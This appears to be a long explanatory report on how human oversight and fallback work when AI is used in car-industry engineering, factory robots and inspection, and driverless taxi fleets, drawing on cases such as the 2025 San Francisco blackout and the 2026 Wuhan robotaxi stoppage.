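Slotosch's proposal can still miss errors in code. Suppose a requirement tells a function to accept engine speeds from 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute, and an AI tool misreads the upper limit as 8,000. If the same tool writes the tests, one of them may confirm that the function accepts 7,000. The test passes, the coverage report shows that every line ran, and static analysis doesn't flag the number. A person has to compare the test with the requirement to catch the error. Scarce human time is therefore well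 spent writing or approving the expected results for safety-related tests, while routine code is left to the automatic checks.

Siddique's proposal is harder to audit because a hazard table based on careful analysis can look identical to one based on an AI draft that somebody skimmed. Assessors would need to know which way of working the team used for each task and where each hazard came from. A team can easily supply this evidence by saving the engineers' list with a time stamp before anyone opens the AI's list.

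### When a draft fails a check or a model turns out to be faulty

A draft that fails a check should remain available to the engineer who has to repair it, but should not reach anyone who might rely on it. The AI hazard analysis tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule. It always saves a readable report, but blocks the PDF and email versions until the report passes eight automatic checks for faults such as vague wording or a reference to an unverified standard. An engineer can override the block only by entering a reason, which the tool records.

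A draft that nobody deals with stays a draft, which is a safe timeout default for an office. The checks mainly cover wording and structure, so a clearly written but wrong hazard will pass. The tool also accepts any text as a reason for an override, so a team should have a second person read the reasons.

The tool also addresses omissions more directly by creating an empty field for every combination of a controller, an action and a type of error. The AI must fill each field by either describing a hazard or explaining why none applies. A HARA tool could do the same for every malfunction and driving situation. Engineers would then see a doubtful "not applicable" rather than nothing, but they would still have to notice if a whole controller was missing.

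If an engineering team learns in May that its model has underestimated severity since March, it has to find every affected rating. Tetteh and colleagues' tool records the model version and settings for each run, along with digital fingerprints of the inputs and answers. With such a record, the team can list the suspect ratings, have engineers redo them without seeing the old results, and trace any changes through to the safety goals and code that depend on them. If the code is already in customers' cars, the correction may require a software update.

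Until the fault is fixed, engineers can do the ratings themselves. Switching automatically to another company's model is riskier here than for office tasks that don't affect safety, because any qualification covers only the original tool and the team's evidence about typical errors may not apply to the replacement. Before switching, the team should run the replacement on past cases with known answers and review its tool confidence level. That review can be short if the original tool was TCL1 because independent tests catch its errors, and the same tests also catch the new model's errors.

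## The factory: robots, inspection and stopping the line

A robot can injure a worker within a second, whereas a faulty hazard analysis may take years to hurt anyone. Factory AI can also let a defective part reach a customer, which calls for a different response. If somebody opens the gate of a sealing cell, the robot has to stop at once, even if that leaves a door half sealed. If a camera finds a gap in the sealant, the door has to stay in the plant, but the robot can usually carry on with the next one.

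| | Injury to a worker | Defective part |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Dangerous movement has stopped and the load is secure | The part is where nobody can ship it or build over it |
| Time to respond | Fractions of a second | Seconds to hours |
| Who responds | An automatic stop; a person decides about the restart | The station, an inspector or a quality manager |
| Main rules | Machinery law, ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 | IATF 16949 and customers' contracts |

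### Keeping the protective stop independent of the AI

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, including its stop functions and protection from unexpected start-up. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers integrating robots into cells. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed the 2025 editions as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them is therefore presumed to conform to the legal requirements they cover.

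A protective stop halts the robot when a safeguard, such as a light curtain, detects a person. In a robot cell that uses AI, the AI plans a path from camera images, and the robot controller turns it into motor commands. A separate safety controller monitors the light curtain and gate switch and can cut the motors' power. If the AI can't change or delay the safety controller's commands, it can still plan a bad path, but it can't keep the robot moving after somebody breaks the light curtain's beam.

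The AI could still make the stop less effective by moving the robot faster. Suppose the curtain and safety controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds to come to rest. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain must be at least that far from the robot's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm. If the AI chooses a faster path and the robot then needs 0.7 seconds to come to rest, the distance rises to 1.28 metres and the curtain is too close. The safety controller therefore has to enforce the speed limit itself, and engineers have to measure the stopping time with the heaviest load.

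### Performance levels

ISO 13849 rates how reliably the safety-related parts of a control system perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. The rating, called the performance level (PL), runs from a to e and is measured in dangerous failures per hour. PL c allows 1 to 3 per million hours, and PL d allows 0.1 to 1. After a dangerous failure, a protective stop would not work if somebody needed it. A plant with 100 cells that each run 6,000 hours a year could have up to 0.6 such failures a year at PL d, or one every 20 months. A failure would injure someone only if they entered the cell before the plant found the fault.

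The level depends on the system's architecture, how long its components last before they fail dangerously, and the share of dangerous failures that its self-tests detect. According to an article in ELE Times, a single channel whose tests detect 90% of dangerous failures needs a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years, while two channels whose tests detect 60% need at least 43 years for a similar result.

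The previous edition of ISO 10218 required safety functions in general to meet PL d and have an architecture that tolerates a single fault. IBF Solutions explains that the new edition gives each function a default level, which designers can depart from if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

| Safety function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous machine functions | PL c |
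| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that the safeguard controls | PL d |
| Enabling function | Trigger a protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keep the speed at or below 250 mm per second | PL d |

The emergency stop probably has a lower level because it is a backup that works only if somebody reaches the button, whereas the protective stop has to work every time a person crosses the beam.

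Performance levels also show why replacing the light curtain with an AI camera is difficult. If 20 people enter a cell each day, a camera model that recognises 99.9% of them would miss one person every 50 days. That is about one miss per 1,200 hours, more than 800 times the highest failure rate for PL d. Hardware faults would raise the camera's failure rate further.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

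The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which will replace the Machinery Directive, applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA). Robots already in use will largely remain under the old rules, but the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that companies that modify machinery will have to assess the risk. A plant that adds an AI planner to an old robot should therefore expect to carry out a risk assessment.

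Manufacturers can approve most machines themselves, but a summary by the European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that need a third-party conformity assessment. Two of them concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machinery with such systems built in.

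Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving". Many engineers would take the term to mean that a model keeps learning in service, but Intertek argues that it covers much more than technologists might assume. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* also reads it as covering AI-based machine-safety systems. A camera model that detects people may therefore need outside assessment even if its maker froze it before sale, an issue that does not arise with a conventional light curtain.

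Annex III of the Regulation also requires that the control systems of self-evolving machinery with some autonomy not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The limit on movement space could apply to an AI path planner too, even if a conventional system performs the protective stop.

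### Entering the cell and restarting it

A robot must not start again just because the light beam is clear, since the person who broke it may have stepped further into the cell. Under ISO 13849, the reset confirms that the safeguards work again, and a separate command then starts the robot. The reset button belongs outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside.

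These rules specify the controls but not the job title of the person who uses them, so the plant has to decide who may restart a cell. A trained operator could restart it after somebody briefly breaks the beam. After a fault, a maintenance technician should confirm the repair before the cell restarts. After an unexplained movement, the cell should stay off until a safety engineer has investigated. The AI may report that it is ready, but it should not be able to reset the safeguards.

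Most entries into a robot cell are for routine reasons, such as freeing a jammed part, and they can be dangerous because a waiting robot looks like a stopped one. If the robot is waiting for a part, freeing the jam may give it the signal to continue. If it is waiting for an answer from a slow AI service, it could move at any moment. Even with the power off, a raised arm can sink and compressed air can close a clamp. A colleague may also reset the cell while someone is out of sight behind a fixture.

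For longer work, technicians therefore switch off the energy supply and each put a personal padlock on the switch. American workplace rules generally allow only the worker who attached a lock to remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer may remove the lock after confirming that they have left and trying to reach them, and must make sure they know about the removal before they next start work. The cell does not restore power automatically after a timeout.

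Some faults can be fixed only while the robot moves. The technician then runs the robot at reduced speed while holding an enabling device, a switch that triggers a protective stop when released. If the technician takes half a second to react, the robot travels 12.5 cm at 250 mm per second, compared with a metre at 2 metres per second. The AI planner should be off in this mode so that the robot moves only as the technician directs.

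### One needle through inspection

Bosch uses AI in series production in India to inspect fuel-injector needles, small parts whose sealing surface must be nearly free of marks. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes the inspection station, which turns each needle in 18 steps while two cameras photograph the shaft and the seat, the region with the sealing line. One model checks the shaft images for a bent or misaligned needle, and the station rejects the needle if the model flags at least three of the 18 images. Another model outlines possible defects on the seat.

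Ten fixed rules, based on the plant's existing quality standards, then determine whether the marks on the seat are acceptable. Near the sealing line, for example, an image may contain one mark smaller than 18 by 18 pixels, but not two. Elsewhere on the lower seat, marks of up to 28 by 28 pixels are acceptable unless the image contains more than five small marks.

Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the station on 380 needles, 104 of them defective. It caught all 104 with or without the rules. The rules reduced the number of good needles it rejected from 159 of 276 (57.6%) to 30 (10.9%). The rules about where a mark lies and how large it may be reduced false rejects to 40 on their own.

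Even with no misses among 104 defective needles, the true miss rate could be almost 3%. The seat model found only 37% of the marked defects in single images, so the station depends on seeing each defect from several angles. If each view gave an independent 37% chance of detection, the model would miss about 1% of defects visible in ten views and 25% of those visible in only three.

The station only accepts or rejects. The last two rows of this table show invented triggers that a plant could add.

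| Decision | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | No mark breaks a rule | The needle goes to assembly |
| Reject | Two small marks near the sealing line | The needle goes to the reject bin with a record of the defect |
| Send to a person | A mark that is five pixels or less below the size limit | An inspector measures it under a microscope |
| Hold the batch | Grinding marks on three needles in a row | All needles since the last good check wait while a technician examines the grinder |

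A person needs to check marks near the size limit because the model's measurements are rough. When it found a defect, the area shared by its box and the correct box averaged 71% of their combined area. If the whole mismatch came from boxes that were too small, a mark 33 pixels wide would measure about 28 and pass. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* notes that each type of defect points to a different cause earlier in production, so the type matters for the batch decision.

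### How many parts people have to re-inspect

Krishnaraj and Chopade do not report a human re-inspection rate, but their results allow an estimate. The station rejected 134 of the 380 test needles, or 35%. That share would be lower in ordinary production, where far fewer needles are defective. If 1% were defective and people re-inspected every reject, they would check 118 of every 1,000 needles, 108 of them good. Without the fixed rules, they would check about 580.

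Re-inspection can also return bad parts to good stock. If the station catches all ten bad needles but inspectors recognise only 80% of them in the reject bin, two go back into good stock. People are prone to this mistake when most of the parts they see are good. A plant can reduce the risk by requiring a measurement, rather than a second look, before anyone releases a rejected part.

False rejects can be much rarer than at Bosch. *DVQI* (2023) describes an electronics inspection system with a false reject rate of 0.11% in a check of 5.7 million components. Its developers compare this with an internal rate of 1.72% and credit the improvement to human corrections after launch. The two rates may come from different mixes of components, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

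### What IATF 16949 requires

IATF 16949 is the car industry's quality management standard, and carmakers commonly require their suppliers to be certified to it. It comes closer than the vehicle safety standards to specifying what a plant should do when an inspection model fails, although it is not law and has no rules specific to AI.

The standard requires contingency plans for keeping customers supplied. IAOB (2022), an office that oversees certification, quotes the events that the plans must cover, including key equipment failures and utility interruptions. A team from several departments must review the plans at least once a year, according to DEKRA's *Delta-Analysis IATF 16949:2016 vs. ISO/TS 16949:2009*. DQS's *What Latest IATF Updates Reveal About Audit Expectations* reports that auditors also want evidence of how a company tested its plan and what it changed afterwards.

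An error-proofing device, such as a sensor that detects a missing clip, prevents a mistake or detects it before the part moves on. An inspection camera can also be one. IATF 16949 requires plants to test these devices with a real or simulated failure, at intervals set in the control plan, the document that lists every check on a part. General Motors' rules are stricter. According to SMR Automotive's *Global Supplier Manual Appendix E*, they require a test at the start of each shift where feasible and a list of the devices staff may bypass.

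Whoever decides whether to allow a bypass has to consider safety, severity and the risk priority number, which multiplies scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The number alone can mislead, because a dangerous defect might score lower (9 × 2 × 3 = 54) than a rattling panel (4 × 5 × 4 = 80).

Clause 8.5.6.1.1 covers backup methods used while a normal control is out of use. The plant must keep a list of its controls and their approved alternatives. Advisera's *Alternative controls and control plan* explains that the customer has to approve the alternatives and that the plant must return to the normal method as soon as possible. The plant must also review the backup daily and be able to trace every part checked this way. After switching back, it must document a "restart verification" for a period that depends on severity, and confirm that every feature of the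 device works again. The clause doesn't specify this period in hours, which puzzled the quality practitioner who quotes it in the forum thread *I have a problem with 8.5.6.1.1 Temporary change of proces controls*.

IATF 16949 also treats a part of unknown or suspect status as nonconforming until the plant shows otherwise, so an empty result field can't mean "pass". These rules may change soon, since IATF Global Oversight plans a new edition for mid-2027, according to its *IATF 16949 2nd edition update information* (2026). The new edition's five priorities include embedded software quality but not AI inspection.

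### An inspection model goes offline at 10:40

The electronics system in *DVQI* broke down every 356 hours on average and was available 99.6% of the time. That works out to an outage of about 85 minutes roughly once every 45 shifts. A plant with a similar system should expect to use its backup method several times a year.

Suppose a needle line makes 300 parts an hour and its AI station stops responding at 10:40. Bosch's automated cycle is 27.3% shorter than its manual one, so one inspector working at the manual pace could check about 218 needles an hour. The plant could handle the outage as follows.

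| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:40 | The line keeps running, and needles without a result go to a locked rack |
| 10:50 | The rack holds 50 needles; the quality lead starts the approved manual method, and the line slows to 218 an hour |
| 12:05 | The station responds again; a technician tests it with known good and bad needles |
| 12:15 | The station passes the test and runs alongside the inspector, who still makes the decisions |
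| 13:15 | The two have agreed for an hour; the quality lead authorises normal operation |

The slower pace reduces output by about 200 needles. A second trained inspector, if one is free, would avoid most of that loss. During the last hour, the station has enough spare capacity to check the 50 needles in the rack, and the quality lead can release them once the station has passed its verification. The plant should record who authorised each release, as the standard requires.

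Bosch can resume manual inspection more easily than many plants because the station's rules come from existing procedures. An inspector with a microscope can apply the same limits in millimetres. If a model had learned its own boundary between good and bad parts, the inspector would have no written limit to follow.

When an inspection model fails, inspectors may not need to check everything themselves. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (2021) describes exhaust systems made by the supplier Faurecia, where a leak test checks all but four of the welds. If the camera system that checks those four fails, inspectors can concentrate on them and leave the rest to the leak test.

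Containment is harder if the station is giving wrong results, because every needle it has inspected since it last passed a test is suspect. If that test was at 6:00, then by 10:40 the plant has 1,400 needles to find. If nonconforming needles have already left the plant, DEKRA notes that the supplier must notify the customer immediately.

### The cost of stopping

In the Neckarsulm example, the plant built one car every 96 seconds, so a ten-minute stop means 6.25 fewer cars. If each lost car costs 2,000 euros, the stop costs 12,500 euros. Suppose a worker suspects that a robot is applying too little sealant. If the worker is right and the line runs for another four hours, 150 cars will each need a 300-euro repair, for a total of 45,000 euros. The stop is worthwhile if the chance that the worker is right is above 28%. If the check took only two minutes, 6% would be enough, so shorter stops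 let people act on weaker suspicions.

Managers see the cost of a stop immediately, while the cost of a defect may appear months later in another department's budget. This encourages people to bypass controls. An auditor can at least see a taped-over gate switch or a silenced sensor. With AI inspection, someone can get the same result by raising the score at which the model rejects a part, and the station keeps running with a screen that looks normal. A plant should therefore treat a new threshold as a change to a process control, with an approval, a record and an end date.

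Frequent false stops create the same pressure. If a camera wrongly stops a robot 20 times a shift for a minute each time, the cell loses 4% of its working time, and somebody will probably look for a way to bypass the camera. Fixing the false stops is safer than relying on a rule against bypassing it.

### Who may stop the line

IATF 16949 requires the people responsible for product quality to have the authority to stop production and shipment. DEKRA reproduces a comment from the oversight office that this implies someone with that authority must always be available. A plant that runs at night therefore needs such a person on the night shift, because parts could ship before a manager at home responds.

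Toyota's andon system lets assembly workers stop the line. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops automatically if the leader hasn't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the station. If a car spends 96 seconds in each station and the worker pulls the cord after 60 seconds, the leader has 36 seconds to respond.

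Pulling the cord escalates a problem, and the line stops by default if nobody responds in time. The worker doesn't have to prove that the problem is real or argue with a supervisor, and a leader's absence doesn't count as approval. An AI inspection station could work the same way for severe defects. The worker should also be able to pull the cord when the AI has passed a part that looks wrong.

The default has to suit the process. Manufacturing Today points out that stopping a machine may be harmless during a changeover but disastrous in a time-sensitive process. A car body left too long in a paint oven can be ruined, so a quality stop there should keep new bodies out and let the ones inside finish.

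Workers also need a suitable control for each kind of stop. If the only button within reach is the emergency stop, they may use it for a crooked part or at the end of a shift. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a normal stop, which ends work safely, for example without dropping the load. IBF Solutions says one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

### Humanoid robots at BMW and Hyundai

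BMW has used Figure 02 humanoid robots to position sheet metal for welding at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW says the robots contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles, according to Fox News' *BMW puts humanoid robots to work building EVs*. The company is also testing Hexagon's AEON humanoid in Leipzig, and eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW is expanding the tests at both sites.

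To plan staffing, a plant would have to know how often a person repositioned a part, reset a robot or took over its job, and the number of vehicles doesn't show this. Each visit may also bring that person close to the welding robots next door, so those robots and the one being helped need to be in a safe state before anyone enters.

Fox News reports that AEON adapts and keeps working when something unexpected happens, rather than stopping. That is useful if a part lies at an odd angle. But if a person steps into its path, a safety function that the adaptive software can't override has to control the response. For a walking robot, that function also has to prevent a fall.

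People are still faster than humanoid robots, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). A worker who takes over from a broken humanoid should therefore not slow the line, which makes the fallback simple for now. The plant still needs someone nearby who has stayed in practice at the task.

In January 2026, Hyundai's South Korean union insisted that no Atlas humanoid robot enter a plant without an agreement between labour and management, according to ClubAlfa's *Humanoid robots are taking over car factories*. The union is mainly concerned about jobs, but such an agreement could also settle who may stop a robot, who may restart it, and how many people stay trained to do its work.

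## Remote support for driverless fleets

A factory can keep a worker near its robots, but a driverless taxi that stops in traffic may be several kilometres from the nearest employee, so help comes first from a control room over a mobile network. If the network fails or everyone in the control room is busy, the car has to handle the situation without help, and other road users have to go around it.

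### Assistance and remote driving

*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how these control rooms work. In remote assistance, a person can tell the car, for example, that the van ahead is parked, but the car still plans its path, steers and brakes, and must check whether it can follow the advice safely.

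A remote driver steers and brakes the car over the network, so any delay in the connection directly affects the driving. At 15 km/h, if the video arrives half a second late, the remote driver starts braking at least two metres too late. A remote assistant can usually tolerate such a delay because, according to developers, their cars ask for help, receive it and act on it from a complete stop.

Rudin and colleagues distinguish three types of interaction.

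| Type | Who starts it | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The car | Confirms or chooses one of the car's proposals | Approves a route around a double-parked van |
| Input | The car | Supplies an answer that the car doesn't have | Draws a route around the van, or identifies an object in the road |
| Request | The control room | Asks the car to change what it is doing | Tells the car to stop safely, or to avoid a street |

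An approval restricts the remote assistant to options the car has already worked out, which limits the harm a careless click can do. It can also lead to automation bias, because the car's proposal is already on the screen. Input gives the assistant more responsibility. Requests are most useful in an emergency because they don't depend on the car detecting a problem.

A remote assistant who confirms that a car may enter a junction can affect whether it hits something, even though control rooms are supposed to keep the fleet running efficiently and leave safety to the car. Rudin and colleagues therefore advise companies to develop, test and operate remote assistance as a safety-critical function until they have enough evidence that it adds no safety risk. The advice, on which MITRE worked with the industry, is expert judgement based on visits to two control rooms, the researchers' experience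 at other companies and comparisons with fields such as aviation.

### Assigned cars or a shared queue

A company can assign each remote assistant a fixed group of cars, or put all requests in one queue for the next free assistant. Assigned assistants follow their cars continuously, so they already know the situation when a request arrives, while an assistant who takes a request from the queue has to work it out from the car's sensors.

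The two methods also work differently in a local emergency. Suppose ten assistants look after 400 cars, 40 each, and a blackout stops the 80 cars assigned to two of them. Those two have 40 requests each while their colleagues wait for work. With a shared queue, each assistant gets eight requests, but cars in other cities that use the same queue also have to wait. Companies can combine the methods by assigning a small team to a group of cars and using a queue within the team. The control room usually needs separate staff for requests it starts itself, because no car's call prompts them.

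Local knowledge can prevent some calls. An assistant who sees a large crowd gathering for an event may realise that the mobile network there is about to become unreliable and ask a supervisor to route cars around the area. Rudin and colleagues recommend training assistants on the areas they cover. They also say that a distant control room complements local teams but can't replace them, since somebody has to collect a car that won't move.

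### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities commission with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The start time of the main outage comes from Smart Cities Dive, and the message to the mayor comes from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

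| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross these junctions without notable trouble |
| 13:09 | The main outage begins |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the road |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for remote assistance rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
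| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Dispatchers send fire crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and tell driverless car companies to avoid the area; a Waymo car then blocks one of the crews |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher who wants that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up parking and recalling cars |
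| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about stuck driverless cars |
| 20:24 | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may go. This is an approval interaction in which the car waits by default if no reply comes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars that normally wait a few seconds for a reply stood in junctions for minutes. The traffic that built up around them could delay other cars, including other Waymos.

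Waymo has not fully explained why the requests surged around 5 pm, five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set around then, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret. A change in the cars' confidence can overload a control room even if traffic stays the same. For example, if a fleet encounters 1,500 dark signals an hour and requests help at 5% of them, and each request takes a minute, the 75 requests would occupy one or two assistants. If the cars start requesting help at half the signals, the 750 requests would require at least 13 assistants.

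Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars in the area affected by the blackout. Some accounts mistake stops for cars and report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure also includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many were due to dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

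The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA believes the true number is higher because staff put emergency work before paperwork. It also warns that it can't use its records to fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

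Emergency dispatchers had no quick way to report a blocked street. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same event therefore weakened both the help for the cars and the city's ability to report when that help failed.

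### Waymo's changes and Koopman's criticism

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and is now adapting them to its current size. It can now mark a district as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context at dark signals and reduces requests. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the hearing, the company said it had also trained more hotline staff, set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, and improved its staffing for major incidents.

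The blackout marker lets cars act without confirmation from remote assistants in cases where they used to request it. This is safer than raising the escalation threshold when staff are busy, because the car has new information about why the signal is dark. But if assistants often told cars to wait, the marker would remove a useful check, and Waymo did not report in its filing how often they did. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company and told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed this extra confirmation.

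Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Fortune (2025) that the incident appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He argued that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

The timeline mostly supports Koopman. Waymo knew about dark signals from noon and about power cuts at its own facilities by 3 pm, when dispatchers were also starting to call the hotline. Yet it didn't suspend rides until 55 minutes after the surge in requests. It had also had a warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

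In Waymo's defence, its cars coped well for most of the afternoon, and a suspension at 3 pm would have left passengers without transport during a blackout. A suspension trigger set in advance, like the one for slowing a factory line, would have avoided this dilemma. The software's design was also partly at fault, because engineers chose to let a car wait in a junction until someone answered.

Staffing probably mattered too, although there are few public figures. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Even if all 70 had been on duty and free, they could not have answered simultaneous requests from a tenth of the 829 cars. Waymo says it can add assistants when demand rises, but it did not tell the hearing how many it had added for surges.

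### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at about 8:57 pm that cars from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, had stopped on the city's roads, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Some were on elevated highways. A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The cars had probably lost all contact with the control room.

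The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety strategy of stopping where they were. This is consistent with a customer service agent telling one passenger that there was a network fault. The lost connection is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

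If that explanation is right, more assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not have received their advice. The cars in San Francisco could still reach the control room but had to wait for a reply. An operator therefore has to prepare for both a long queue and a lost connection, and can learn little about one by testing the other.

Passengers also had trouble reaching anyone. One waited ten minutes after reading on a screen that help would come within five, then pressed the emergency button and got through in seconds. Another said the system repeatedly cut off calls from the button, and that it took more than 20 calls to the customer hotline to reach a person, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some did not want to step out into fast traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. An emergency button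 on a separate network from the car's data link would be a sensible precaution.

### A stop in a traffic lane

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) says that police reported no injuries, but that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. Stopping is a poor safe state on roads where other drivers don't expect it.

The car industry calls the safe state of an automated vehicle a minimal risk condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard that defines driving automation levels to set a minimum for what counts as one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in a moving lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably rank as level 3 rather than level 4. A level 4 car is supposed to deal with its own failures, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Under Smith's test, a company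 that wants to call its cars level 4 would have to show what the cars do while waiting for help.

Rudin and colleagues accept that stopping in place is sometimes the safest choice, but they also describe a "soft stop", in which the car slows gradually while a remote assistant studies the situation. If no advice arrives within a safe time, the car pulls over. To make a lost connection less likely, a car can connect to several mobile networks or to a satellite. When the signal is weak, it can stop sending video and transmit only basic data such as its position. It can also choose routes with better coverage. If it still gets stuck, a recovery crew has to fetch it, so the operator should station crews near the places where cars are most likely to get stuck.

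### Tesla's collisions under remote control

Remote driving avoids some of these delays, since a person can steer a stuck car out of the way. But Tesla has reported collisions that happened while a remote operator was in control, which means the fallback itself either caused the crash or failed to prevent it.

The number of collisions alone does not show how risky remote driving is, because the total number of remote interventions is unpublished. Two collisions would be a serious problem in 200 interventions but might not be in 200,000. Even with the total, comparing remote driving with ordinary driving would be unfair to the operators, because they take over mainly when a car is already in difficulty. A regulator would need to know how often operators took control, how fast the cars were moving and how long the video delay was.

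### Taking a fleet off the road

When many cars have the same problem, handling them one at a time is too slow. The operator needs ways to control the whole fleet, and each has a drawback.

| Measure | What it achieves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence, a boundary on the digital map that keeps cars out of an area | Keeps more cars from entering a fire scene or blackout | Cars already inside have to get out |
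| No new trips | Reduces the number of cars in use as trips end | Cars with passengers stay on the road |
| Pull over and park | Clears traffic lanes quickly | Cars need legal spaces, and passengers may be far from their destinations |
| Return to depots in waves | Empties the streets without a rush at the gate | Takes time, and cars may have to cross the affected area |
| Full suspension | Keeps the fleet off the road until staff find the cause | Passengers lose the service, possibly for months |

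Waymo used several of these in San Francisco. It stopped offering rides, told cars to pull over, and then brought them back in waves. If a depot can admit three cars a minute, 300 cars take 100 minutes to enter, and without waves most of them would queue in the street. A video from that evening shows Waymos sitting outside a depot with their indicators flashing.

A suspension also takes effect slowly. Reports of stuck cars in San Francisco peaked in the two hours after Waymo stopped the service, possibly because hundreds of cars still had to find parking or cross dark junctions on the way home. An operator therefore has to suspend service well before its control room is overwhelmed. For example, it could stop new trips in a district when the oldest request has waited one minute, and tell empty cars to park when that wait reaches three minutes. These limits are invented, and a real operator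 would have to set them from its own records.

The operator is usually the only party that can act within minutes. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock. A company with such a team should let the manager on shift suspend service in a district without asking the commercial team for approval. As with a factory line, someone under less pressure to resume should approve the restart.

San Francisco's government could only ask Waymo to remove its cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's co-chief executive to get them "off the road immediately" and that the company complied. Text messages in Mass Transit suggest that he did not learn straight away that Waymo had already suspended its service. At 8:24 pm, two and a half hours after the suspension, he was still asking whether the cars were completely off the roads. State agencies can suspend a company's permit, but not quickly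 enough to clear a junction.

Chinese authorities intervened more forcefully, but only after the outage. Baidu stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day, and its operations there remained suspended while local officials investigated. National regulators also stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles across the industry, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They resumed after a safety review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

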